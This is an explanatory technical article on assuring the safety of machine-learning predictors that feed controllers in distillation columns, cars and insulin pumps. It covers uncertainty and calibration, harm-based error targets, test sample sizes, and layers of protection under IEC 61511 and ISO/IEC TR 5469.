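# Safety assurance for machine learning predictions that drive control actions in industrial plants, vehicles and medical monitors

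## How a learned prediction becomes a control action

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for chemical plants, vehicles and medical devices whose controls respond to measurements. Some of these systems now also respond to a predictor, which is a model learned from data that estimates a present or future quantity, such as the composition of a liquid, a pedestrian's next move or a patient's glucose in half an hour. A wrong estimate can make the controller open a valve, keep a car at speed or deliver insulin, which cannot be removed once given. Assurance therefore has to cover how large the predictor's errors may be, how often they may occur, and whether anyone can detect them at the time.

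### The loop and three examples

Control engineers call the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting a control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its parts: sensors that measure, a controller that works from the measurements and from set points (the values the operator wants), and actuators such as valves, switches and motors that carry out the controller's commands. Disturbances change the process, the sensors register the change, and the cycle starts again. A predictor sits between the sensors and the controller and turns the available measurements into an estimate of the quantity that matters.

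| | Distillation column | Car | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Gauges on the column | Cameras, often radar | Glucose sensor under the skin |
| Predictor estimates | Butane in the product now | Whether a pedestrian will step out | Glucose in 30 minutes |
| Controller decides | Heat and flow | Brake, slow or carry on | Insulin rate |
| Actuators | Valves | Brakes and motor | Pump |

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Its controller needs to know the product's composition, but composition analyzers are costly and slow, so *Robust Nonlinear Soft Sensor for Online Estimation of Product Compositions* (2025) estimates composition from temperatures inside the column. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) describes a column that removes butane from gasoline. Seven readings from around the column arrive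 every 6 minutes, but a butane measurement takes 45, so each butane result describes the column as it was eight sets of readings earlier. A soft sensor fills this gap by predicting a quantity that is hard to measure from others that are easy to measure, as *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, 2026) describes. If the estimate drifts, the controller acts on the error for most of an hour before an analyzer result can show it.

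A car approaching a person at the curb has only seconds to act. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) distinguishes between the decision to start crossing, what people do if the situation turns unsafe once they are on the road, and the choice to cross all lanes at once or stop between them. People assess the approaching vehicles before deciding whether and when to step out, so the car's predictor has to account for the car's own behavior.

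Insulin pumps treat diabetes by delivering insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin lowers it dangerously. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that most automated systems forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead and that many adjust delivery every five minutes. Control-IQ+, pump software that the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared in April for an extended use, works from a 30-minute forecast. When the forecast is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), the pump keeps to the background rate in the user's settings. Below that range, it reduces the rate. According to the diabetes publication diaTribe, the original Control-IQ also raises the rate above 160 mg/dL, gives a correction dose up to once an hour above 180, and stops background insulin below 70.

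Most commercial insulin pumps use model predictive control. The controller uses a model to predict the results of several candidate actions, applies the first part of the best one, and repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. The model doesn't have to come from machine learning, but a learned model can do some or all of this work. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which a neural network controller kept participants' glucose in the target range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established predictive controller. The neural network controller needed a sixth of the computation.

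### Where the clinician stands

With the insulin pump, the clinician is involved mostly before automatic control starts. Control-IQ+ requires a prescription, and the user enters a body weight and a total daily insulin requirement, which a health care provider should help to establish. The software then raises, lowers and suspends background insulin without requiring anyone's approval.

When a bedside monitor forecasts low blood pressure, the clinician acts as the controller. The monitor displays the forecast, and the clinician decides whether to give fluid or a drug. Patients can also act as the controller. In *GlucoseGo*, Russon, Allen and colleagues (2026) used records of 16,430 exercise sessions to build a tool that rates the risk of low glucose as a person starts to exercise, and the person then decides how to respond.

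Having a person decide whether to act on a prediction gives less protection than one might hope. Sergazinov, Armandpour and Gaynanova (2022), in *Gluformer*, point out that patients who see a forecast rise in blood glucose may take extra insulin, and if the forecast is wrong, their blood glucose may fall dangerously low. Neve, in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, an opinion article for chemical engineers, describes a plant where an AI system suggested replacing a temperature sensor when the actual fault was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still faulty, and a furnace caught fire.

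### Why one number is not enough

Suppose the forecast is 120 mg/dL. That is inside the pump's middle band, and a controller that receives only this number leaves the insulin rate alone. Whether it should depends on the chance that glucose will in fact fall below 70, the usual threshold for a low. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance is

P(glucose < 70) = Φ((70 − 120)/σ),

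where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 10 the threshold lies five standard deviations below the forecast, and the chance is about 3 in 10 million. With σ = 30 it lies only 1.67 below, and the chance is about 5 in 100, more than a hundred thousand times as high.

The right dose also depends on the size of the forecast errors. If a hypothetical controller may accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of glucose falling below 70 mg/dL, the forecast must be at least 3.09 standard deviations above 70. That is 101 mg/dL when the standard deviation of the errors (σ) is 10, and 163 when σ is 30. With a forecast of 120, the controller could give slightly more insulin if σ is 10 but should cut delivery if σ is 30. It should cut delivery early, because suspending the pump does not remove insulin already in the body.

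An error of 30 mg/dL is ordinary when predicting glucose an hour ahead. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested seven trained forecasting models on patients from four clinical trials and found root-mean-square errors of 22 to 35 mg/dL at 60 minutes. Assuming that glucose would not change gave errors of 28 to 38 mg/dL. The pump predicts only 30 minutes ahead, which is easier.

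A designer still cannot use such an average as σ in the formula, because it mixes quiet nights with mealtimes. Sergazinov and colleagues point out that the usual training method, minimizing squared error, amounts to assuming the same bell-shaped error distribution for every forecast, which glucose data typically violate. They trained one network under this assumption and again with a more flexible error distribution. The percentage errors of the 60-minute forecasts were almost the same, 7.82 and 7.78. But the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gave more probability to the values that then occurred, rose from −12.82 to −2.67. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore have missed the large difference between the two models' uncertainty estimates.

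A single-number prediction can be more badly wrong for the pedestrian, who will either step out or stay on the curb. A predictor that averages these two outcomes puts the pedestrian half a step into the road, which matches neither outcome, and a car that plans around that position has prepared for the wrong event.

### Noise in the world, ignorance in the model

Part of the spread around a forecast, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from variation in the world that the model's inputs do not capture. Two afternoons with identical sensor readings can end at different glucose levels because the patient walked home one day and took the bus the other. More training data of the same kind will not remove this uncertainty, though a new sensor might. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, arises because the training data fit several models that make different predictions for the case at hand. More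 data can reduce it if they cover the right conditions.

The two variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(noise) + σ²(ignorance).

Noise of 10 mg/dL and disagreement of 28 mg/dL among plausible models combine to give a total of about 30 mg/dL. A controller that counts only the noise calculates the chance of a low as 3 in 10 million when it is really 5 in 100. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (Tan and McBeth, 2026) criticizes a 2023 glucose forecaster for the reverse mistake of basing its confidence bands on uncertainty about the model and leaving out the noise.

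Ignorance is the harder part of the uncertainty to estimate, because it matters most where there are no data to estimate it from. Training constrains a model's output near the training examples. Further away, the output depends on how the fitted curve happens to extend, and if the same network also produces the uncertainty estimate, that estimate is just as unconstrained. For example, suppose a simple classifier adds up weighted inputs into a score s and reports 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability that a pedestrian will step out. A score of 2 gives 88%. If every input becomes five times as large, the score becomes 10 and the probability rises to 99.995%, even though the input is now well outside the training data.

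Dangerous situations are often unfamiliar. *Machine learning in safety critical industry domains* (Linnosmaa, Tikka and colleagues, 2020) notes that engineers build safety systems to fail very rarely, so there are few records of failures to learn from.

One remedy is to measure separately how unfamiliar an input is. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor with one signal for the model's own uncertainty and another for the input's distance from the training data, scaled by the spread of those data. Using the distance to set aside a fifth of the test cases raised accuracy on the rest by at most 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy on the discarded fifth was therefore at most about 1.6 points below the average, so the distance separated good predictions from bad ones rather weakly on that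 test. It might do better on inputs less like the training data.

### Checking an uncertainty estimate

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. For the forecast of 120, the 95% interval runs from about 100 to 140 when σ is 10, and from about 61 to 179 when σ is 30. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, and a miss is a case in which it does not. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated on a given dataset if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time and its 50% intervals half the time.

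A model's reported error applies only to the data used to measure it. *Reusable Surrogate Models for Distillation Columns* (2025) reports 95% intervals of roughly ±0.035 in mole fraction, with widths set by conformal prediction, a method that sizes intervals from past errors. The true values came from a detailed simulation, so the intervals describe how closely the model follows the simulator, not how closely it follows a real column with worn trays and drifting gauges.

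At the 30-minute horizon, Tan and McBeth's best glucose model had an average gap of 3 percentage points between stated and observed coverage, compared with 9 for the same type of network with a different uncertainty method. Their data came from 25 patients. They trained on the earliest 60% of each patient's record and tested on the last 20%, so the result applies to patients whose earlier data was used for training, and the gap may well be different for a new patient.

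Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build and test a predictor and the data it receives in operation. It can come from new people. Galeano and colleagues observe that trials of insulin systems have often left out frail older adults, whose response to insulin can be less predictable. It can also come from changes in how a plant is run. Chen and colleagues warn that a soft sensor may rely on variables that correlate with the target without causing it, and such correlations can vanish when operators change how they run the column. Choosing inputs by direct causal influence gave a useful but limited improvement, reducing the error in the worst scenario by about 8% compared with the team's own less strict causal method.

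Shift can make prediction intervals less reliable even when their average coverage looks right. If intervals cover 99% of cases in steady operation and 59% in upsets, and upsets make up a tenth of the test data, average coverage is 95%. A plant that spends more time in upsets than the test data did will have more misses, even if the model hasn't changed.

A maker can anticipate the shift that comes with extending a device to new patients. When Tandem Diabetes Care applied to add pregnancy to the uses of Control-IQ+, it did no new software testing and relied on a randomized trial with 91 pregnant women. The control functions it listed were the same as before, but it needed evidence of how they performed in these patients.

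### When nothing is broken

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a column filling up with flammable liquid. At the Texas City refinery in March 2005, a distillation tower overfilled, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard poses no unacceptable risk. For the column, this usually means shutting the feed and turning off the heating, and for the car it means standing still, clear of traffic. The insulin pump has no lasting safe state, because stopping delivery protects against low blood glucose but, if it goes on, lets glucose climb to harmful levels. Engineers also separate random hardware failures from design faults. Nobody can predict exactly when a valve or sensor will wear out, but engineers can use failure rates from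 the field to estimate how often it will happen, and a spare can take over. A design fault is present in every copy from the start and appears whenever the triggering conditions occur, so an identical spare would fail in the same way.

A learned model can be dangerous even when its hardware works and its software runs as built. This resembles a design fault, but the error comes from the training data rather than from an engineer's instruction. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the background insulin in simulation, six forecasters predicted the wrong direction of the glucose response in more than 90% of cases. In the training records, the simulated pump had given more insulin when glucose was high or rising, and the forecasters had apparently learned that association instead of insulin's real effect. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, names IEC 61508 as one of the documents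 that define functional safety for process plants, and criticizes research in the field for concentrating on mechanical failures and on single causes that disable several parts at once, while giving too little attention to model uncertainty.

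## Setting a safety target for the prediction

How much prediction error a system can tolerate depends on the harm an error could cause and how much room the controller has left to avoid it. Engineers therefore start by identifying the harm and the prediction error that leads to it. They then calculate the margin, which is how wrong the prediction can be before the controller can no longer prevent the harm. They use this margin to set an error bound and decide how often the predictor may exceed it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) also derives requirements on the model's output from the hazards of the whole system, rather than using generic performance measures.

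A prediction can be too high, too low, too late or missing, and usually only some of these errors are dangerous.

| | Car | Insulin pump | Distillation column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Car hits a pedestrian | Glucose falls dangerously low | Butane boils out of stored gasoline and may ignite |
| Dangerous error | Step predicted late or missed | Forecast too high | Butane estimate too low |
| Opposite error | Needless braking | Needless cut in insulin | Wasted heat |
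| Margin | Distance beyond the stopping distance | Forecast glucose above 70 mg/dL | Gap between the estimate and the butane limit |

The Control-IQ+ pump, for example, reduces insulin only when the forecast is below 112.5 mg/dL. If glucose is really heading below 70 mg/dL, the pump will fail to reduce insulin only if the forecast is more than 42.5 mg/dL too high. Smaller overestimates can also do harm by making the reduction too small.

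Test results are hard to judge without a requirement based on the harm that a wrong prediction could cause. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) studied a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centerline. They measured the network's errors in a flight simulator and modeled the error distribution. But they had no accuracy requirement, so they could not calculate the probability that the network was accurate enough.

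### The car's margin

Take a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m.

If the car predicts the pedestrian's step 0.3 s late, it travels another 4.5 m before it starts to react.

Whether those 4.5 m matter depends on how far the car is from the pedestrian's path when the prediction is due. If the distance is 30 m, a timely prediction lets the car stop with 3.75 m to spare. The car covers that margin in 0.25 s, which is therefore the error bound. If the prediction is 0.3 s late, the car reaches the pedestrian's path at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h). If the distance were 26.25 m, there would be no margin, and the same delay would mean an impact at 7.3 m/s (26 km/h).

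On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 35.6 m to stop, so it cannot stop within 30 m even with a perfect prediction. An error bound therefore applies only within a stated operating range, the conditions for which engineers designed and assured the system. Vehicle standards call this range the operational design domain.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an emergency braking system for pedestrians, built in a simulator. When the radar detects that a collision is less than 4 s away, a learned component decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The team confirmed the 4 s threshold by calculating braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h, the top speed in SMIRK's operating range, a car covers 78 m in 4 s. With the delay and braking figures used above, it would stop in about 41 m, which leaves about 1.9 s to recognize the pedestrian.

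*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) requires the system's average confidence in recognizing a pedestrian to reach a threshold while the car is still beyond its stopping distance, and to remain at or above it. If confidence drops again, the car may release the brakes too early.

### Why average error is the wrong target

A predictor that is always 0.1 s late never exceeds the car's 0.25 s bound on lateness. One that is exactly right in 98% of encounters and 5 s late in the other 2% has the same average error, but it exceeds the bound in that 2%. One that is always 0.3 s early has three times the average error and never exceeds the bound.

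The target should therefore cover only errors that are in the dangerous direction and larger than the bound:

P(prediction more than 0.25 s late) ≤ p,

where p is the permitted frequency per encounter and a missed step counts as late. AMLAS gives a simple example of the asymmetry: mistaking a 40 mph speed sign for 30 mph matters less than mistaking it for 70. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the international standards organization, also classifies errors by their safety impact.

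The opposite error needs its own limit, because a car that brakes when nobody is in its path may be struck from behind. In some systems this limit is the stricter one. The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but it allowed the component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and to report a false pedestrian in at most 0.1% of images. The driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has no chance to counteract braking the system starts by mistake, so these limits would not suit a car without a driver.

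Raw error counts can also hide a dangerous weakness. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, scored each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required, and each phantom object by the speed the car would have lost in braking for it. They tested three detection systems on two sets of recorded drives, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for being critical. On one set, a system using cameras and laser sensors reported fewer phantom cars than a system using lasers alone (3,440 against 36,239) but had more critical misses (919 against 696). The number of critical misses is only a rough guide to danger, since about 90% of them were outside the car's path.

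### How often the predictor may exceed the bound

The permitted frequency also comes from the harm. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the calculation in ISO 21448, a vehicle standard for hazards that can arise without any malfunction. The maker first sets an acceptable rate of harm, for example from accident statistics for human drivers. Not every hazardous error ends in harm, so the permitted rate of errors is higher:

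permitted error rate = acceptable rate of harm / P(harm, given the error).

Suppose the maker accepts one collision per million encounters in which a pedestrian steps out. Suppose also that only one late prediction in 100 ends in a collision, because the gap is usually longer than 30 m or the pedestrian steps back. The predictor may then exceed its bound at most once in 10,000 encounters.

The figure of one in 100 needs its own evidence. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) presents a model for this step that estimates the failure rate of the whole vehicle from perception errors and the traffic situations a car meets. Betschinske and colleagues caution that such probabilities can depend on the system, because an automated car influences the situations it gets into. A figure from an older car may therefore be wrong for a new one.

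If other components can cause the same harm, they share the allowance. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) divides the allowance using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause an accident.

The target also has to use the right unit, because a camera system may make ten predictions a second and an error on one image rarely causes an accident. *The missing link* (2021) describes how hazards arise from sequences of errors. For example, if a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, it may get that vehicle's speed wrong and turn left in front of it.

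SMIRK has a requirement for sequences as well as for single images. In 99% of sequences of five images, the component may miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. Meeting a 7% limit on single images would not ensure this. If misses were independent, a component that missed the pedestrian in 7% of images would miss two or more out of five in about 4% of sequences, four times the 1% allowed. Real misses tend to come in runs because successive images look alike, so the sequences have to be tested directly.

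### How much testing a target needs

Suppose the predictor gets through n independent encounters without exceeding its bound. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A target of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

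Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect. Thoroughness matters for a predictor too, because if the test log records only half of the late predictions, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups, where data quickly become scarce. If 1,500 of the 30,000 encounters took place at night, the bound for night driving rises to 1 in 500.

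The confidence level is also a choice. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example in ISO 21448 uses 67%. By their formula, raising this to 99% makes the test about 4.2 times as long, although they give the figure as 4.6.

At 95% confidence, a predictor that fails at exactly the permitted rate, once in 10,000 encounters, has a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires 30,000 encounters without a failure. This does not mean that a predictor that passes is 95% likely to meet the target. Predictors that do better than the target also often fail the test. One that fails once in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a predictor would need a failure rate nearly 30 times lower than the target.

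A team has to choose the length of a test in advance, even though it may be tempted to extend the test after a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 encounters. Suppose the team plans for 30,000 with no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,000. A predictor exactly at the limit now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance again. Some test designs allow repeated looks at the data, but they also fix their stopping rules in advance.

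### When failures come in clusters

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but the causes of prediction errors often persist. Low sun may blind a camera along a whole street, and a glucose sensor may read high for hours. If encounters succeed or fail together in groups of ten, 30,000 encounters amount to only 3,000 independent trials. With no errors observed, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

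The number of independent trials, n, also depends on the claim. Tan and McBeth's glucose data cover 25 patients, so n is 25 for a claim about new patients, even with thousands of forecasts. Even if a predictor had worked for all 25, it could still fail for up to 11% of new patients.

The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) points out that software updates and changing environments can break this assumption. For example, a summer without failures is weak evidence about how the system will perform in winter or after the model is retrained.

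### Why rare events need more than test data

Targets for the rarest harms can take an impractical amount of testing to verify. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates the test distance for a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, half its figure for human drivers. With 95% confidence and a safety factor of 2, test cars would have to drive about 844 million miles without a failure, which would take a thousand cars 17 years at 50,000 miles a year each. A large commercial fleet could cover that distance sooner, but only after release, and probably with several versions of the software.

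Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing road testing and found none could fully replace it. One of the more promising is to study events that are more common than the failure. For automatic braking, a team can measure how often the system wrongly predicts a collision and, separately, how often such a prediction triggers the brakes. Multiplying the two gives the rate of needless braking. This reduces road testing only if the team can estimate the second figure from existing recordings, which may come from an older system that behaves differently.

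Simulation can produce thousands of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Linnosmaa and colleagues suggest using detailed plant simulations to supply failure cases missing from real records. But additional runs only measure the simulator more precisely. In an illustrative example, Zhao and colleagues compare 500 road encounters, 3.4% of them near misses, with 2,000 simulated ones, 2.9% of them near misses. They conclude with 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points. They then run 50,000 simulated encounters, which narrows the 95% interval for the simulator's near-miss rate to 2.7–3.0%.

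The uncertainty about the real road is still much larger than that interval. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would be useless for a target of 1 in 10,000, because it is 200 times as large. The road sample would not help either, because 500 encounters would probably contain no failures to compare with the simulator's.

Selected hard cases give more information per test about known dangers. If 1% of encounters are with people stepping out between parked cars at night, 30,000 ordinary encounters include only about 300 of them. A team can stage more than that on a test track. To turn the results into a failure rate for normal operation, it must weight each kind of encounter by how common it is:

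overall failure rate = sum of (failure rate for each kind × its share of encounters).

If the predictor fails in 1 in 200 of these night crossings, those failures add 1 in 20,000 to the overall rate, half of the allowance. In a district where such crossings are twice as common, the failures use up the whole allowance. The sum also leaves out any kind of encounter that nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues show that ordinary driving can find faults sooner than tests of hard cases if the failures occur in a common kind of encounter and the team divides its tests equally among many kinds.

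An independent safeguard makes the predictor's target easier to meet. Suppose a separate radar brake catches 99 of every 100 late predictions. The predictor may then be late once in 100 encounters, and the two together will fail once in 10,000. About 300 trials of each without a failure would support these figures, though with only about 90% confidence in both at once.

This multiplication works only if the two fail independently. If heavy rain makes both fail in one encounter in 1,000, the combination fails at least that often, however well each does in other weather. Betschinske and colleagues say that engineers need detailed knowledge of a system's internals to rule out shared causes of failure. Testing the combination directly would again take 30,000 encounters. Process plants use a formal version of this multiplication, called layer-of-protection analysis.

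### What an assessor should look for

A safety target stated as mean accuracy is a warning sign. For example, one of SMIRK's requirements is 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 m. Its developers took this number from an example in AMLAS and later checked it in system tests, but did not derive it from a braking margin. An assessor should ask what harm such a target is meant to prevent, which direction of error it limits, and how the developer calculated it.

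Another fault is an undefined operating range, because a failure rate means little if nobody knows which encounters it covers. SMIRK is a good example of a well-defined range, which is limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. This is too narrow for a real car, but an assessor can tell whether a given encounter falls inside it, which would be unclear if the range were just "urban driving".

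The developer may also have chosen the target after seeing the results. If the worst prediction in a test was 0.38 s late, a bound of 0.4 s set afterwards means the test shows no failures, even though the braking calculation allowed only 0.25 s. Testing many versions and reporting only the one that passed has a similar effect. If 20 versions all fail exactly as often as the limit allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing its own independent test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An assessor should ask for the results of every version and for a record, dated before the first test, of the error bound, permitted failure frequency, number of trials and stopping rule.

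## Fitting a learned controller into a plant's layers of protection

Process plants keep the equipment that runs the process separate from the equipment that prevents accidents. The basic process control system continuously reads sensors and adjusts valves. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it acts only when a measurement passes a fixed limit, usually by shutting off a feed or heat source. Engineers call this a trip. A soft sensor or learned controller normally belongs to the control system. Its errors affect how often the plant needs a trip, and they can also cause a safeguard that relies on the same prediction to fail.

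The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the rules for this separation. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. On a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis, its president Ed Marszal, who helps to write IEC 61511, compares a plant to an onion. The process is at the center, surrounded by normal control. The next layers prevent accidents and include relief valves, trips and operators who respond to alarms. After those come water sprays and other measures that limit the damage, and then the emergency services.

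A protection layer is a safeguard that can prevent an accident by itself when normal control fails. The standards sort trips and similar safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often they are allowed to fail when the plant needs them. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a training course from the control-system maker Honeywell, sets out the scale.

| Level | Failures when needed | Risk reduction factor |
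|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

### How much credit normal control can earn

Companies often put protective logic in the control system too, and want credit for it. Marszal's example is a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The trip puts out the flame, but restarting the furnace is slow and expensive, so many plants first have the control system turn the burner down to a minimum flame. This makes the plant safer, but clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511 caps the credit for any such layer at a risk reduction factor of 10, so the analyst must assume it fails at least once in ten demands.

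Clause 8.2.2 limits how reliable an analyst may assume normal control to be. When a control failure starts an accident, the analyst must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years, which most companies round to one every ten. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal agrees with the many engineers who find this pessimistic, since it implies ten such failures a year even in a small plant with 100 control loops. He still defends the limit, because people can change a control loop or switch it to manual with much less oversight than a safety system receives. A company that wants to claim a lower rate has to design, test and run the loop as a safety system of at least SIL 1.

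This reasoning doesn't carry over well to a predictor. Companies apply 0.1 a year to every loop without studying each one, and they are thinking of worn parts and human slips. A predictor can also fail because the plant no longer resembles the predictor's training data, and there is no general reason to expect this only once in ten years. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below 0.1 a year with 95% confidence takes 30 years of operation without a dangerous error. Without such evidence, 0.1 is the lowest figure an analyst should consider, and the right one may be higher.

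Independence is usually the hardest condition to meet. Clause 9.3.4 allows at most two items in one accident sequence to run through the control system. These can be the failure that starts the sequence and one protection layer, or two layers if the sequence started elsewhere. If the furnace's flow controller fails and the plant relies on a temperature alarm and the minimum-flame logic, all three run through the control system, so only one safeguard can count. It has to be the alarm, because the minimum-flame logic reads the same flow sensor as the failed controller. If a pump with its own manual switch fails instead, both safeguards can count, and together they reduce the risk by a factor of 100.

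Marszal's fault-tree calculations support that factor of 100, but not a factor of 1,000, if the two layers share only the central processor and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. A standby processor doesn't help much because it takes over only if the system detects the fault in the first one. Clause 9.4 also requires engineers to look for shared causes of failure outside the electronics. For example, two gauges with separate connections to the same vessel can both clog with the same deposit.

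### A soft sensor that reads too low

In layer-of-protection analysis, the analyst estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the yearly frequency of the starting event by each independent layer's probability of failure.

Suppose a vessel holds a foaming liquid whose level is hard to measure, so the controller uses a soft sensor. About once in five years, the estimate is so far below the real level that the controller starts to overfill the vessel. Separate switches near the top set off an alarm and a trip. Operators fail to respond correctly to 1 alarm in 10, which is the usual assumption in Goteti's list of credits, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. The vessel then overfills

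0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year,

or once in 5,000 years. The result changes a great deal if the safeguards use the soft sensor instead of their own switches.

| What the safeguards read | Calculation | Overfills |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip have their own switches | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 5,000 years |
| Alarm reads the soft sensor | 0.2 × 1 × 0.01 | Once in 500 years |
| Alarm and trip both read the soft sensor | 0.2 × 1 × 1 | Once in 5 years |

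An alarm that reads the soft sensor earns no credit as a protection layer, because it stays silent when the estimate is too low. A routine test would not reveal the problem, because the alarm sounds as it should when a technician feeds it a high level. A second soft sensor is little better if it uses the same inputs or training records.

A layer that shares only some causes of failure with the estimate also gives less protection, and the loss is greatest for the most reliable layer. Suppose 5% of the wrong estimates have a cause, such as a deposit in the vessel, that also disables one of the switches. If it disables the alarm's switch, the alarm layer fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5% of cases instead of 10%, and overfilling becomes about 1.5 times as frequent. If it disables the trip's switch, the trip fails in about 6% of cases instead of 1%, and overfilling becomes about six times as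 frequent.

Whether once in 5,000 years is acceptable depends on the harm. In Goteti's worked example, a company accepts an event that kills one person if it happens at most once in 100,000 years. A pressure controller fails once in ten years, and a relief valve and a trip each fail once in 100 demands. Together, these rates just meet the limit. Goteti also adds a high-pressure alarm to the controller but rightly gives it no credit in the calculation, because the controller is the part that fails.

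If overfilling the vessel could also kill someone, the same limit would allow its trip to fail only once in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3. If the alarm reads the soft sensor, the trip could fail only once in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. Even a perfect model in the soft sensor would cut the calculated risk by only a little more than half, because clause 8.2.2 doesn't let the company assume fewer than about 0.09 control failures a year. To claim a larger reduction, the company would have to treat the whole control loop as a safety system.

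### Where a learned model can sit

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A learned model can be part of a safety function, such as a trip that acts on a predicted level. It can control equipment that conventional safety functions guard. Engineers can also use it to design a safety function. The report contains guidance but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged.

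The report also grades each application by how closely the model is involved in safety. The examples below apply its levels to the vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | A learned trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot decide automatically | A model that checks the trip's switch for faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A tool that proposes trip settings |
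| C | Outside the safety function, can affect it indirectly | The soft sensor in the level controller |
| D | Isolated, with no effect on the safety function | A model that forecasts the energy bill |

The soft sensor is at level C because its errors change how often the plant needs the trip. If engineers connect the trip to the soft sensor, the model moves to A1, even if its code is unchanged. The scheme assumes that models at levels A to C learn only during development, and it allows only models at level D to keep learning in operation.

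The second part of the scheme is a technology class. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. For Class II, they cover part of the work, and developers can fill the gap with other methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, the report identifies no adequate methods at any level except D. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

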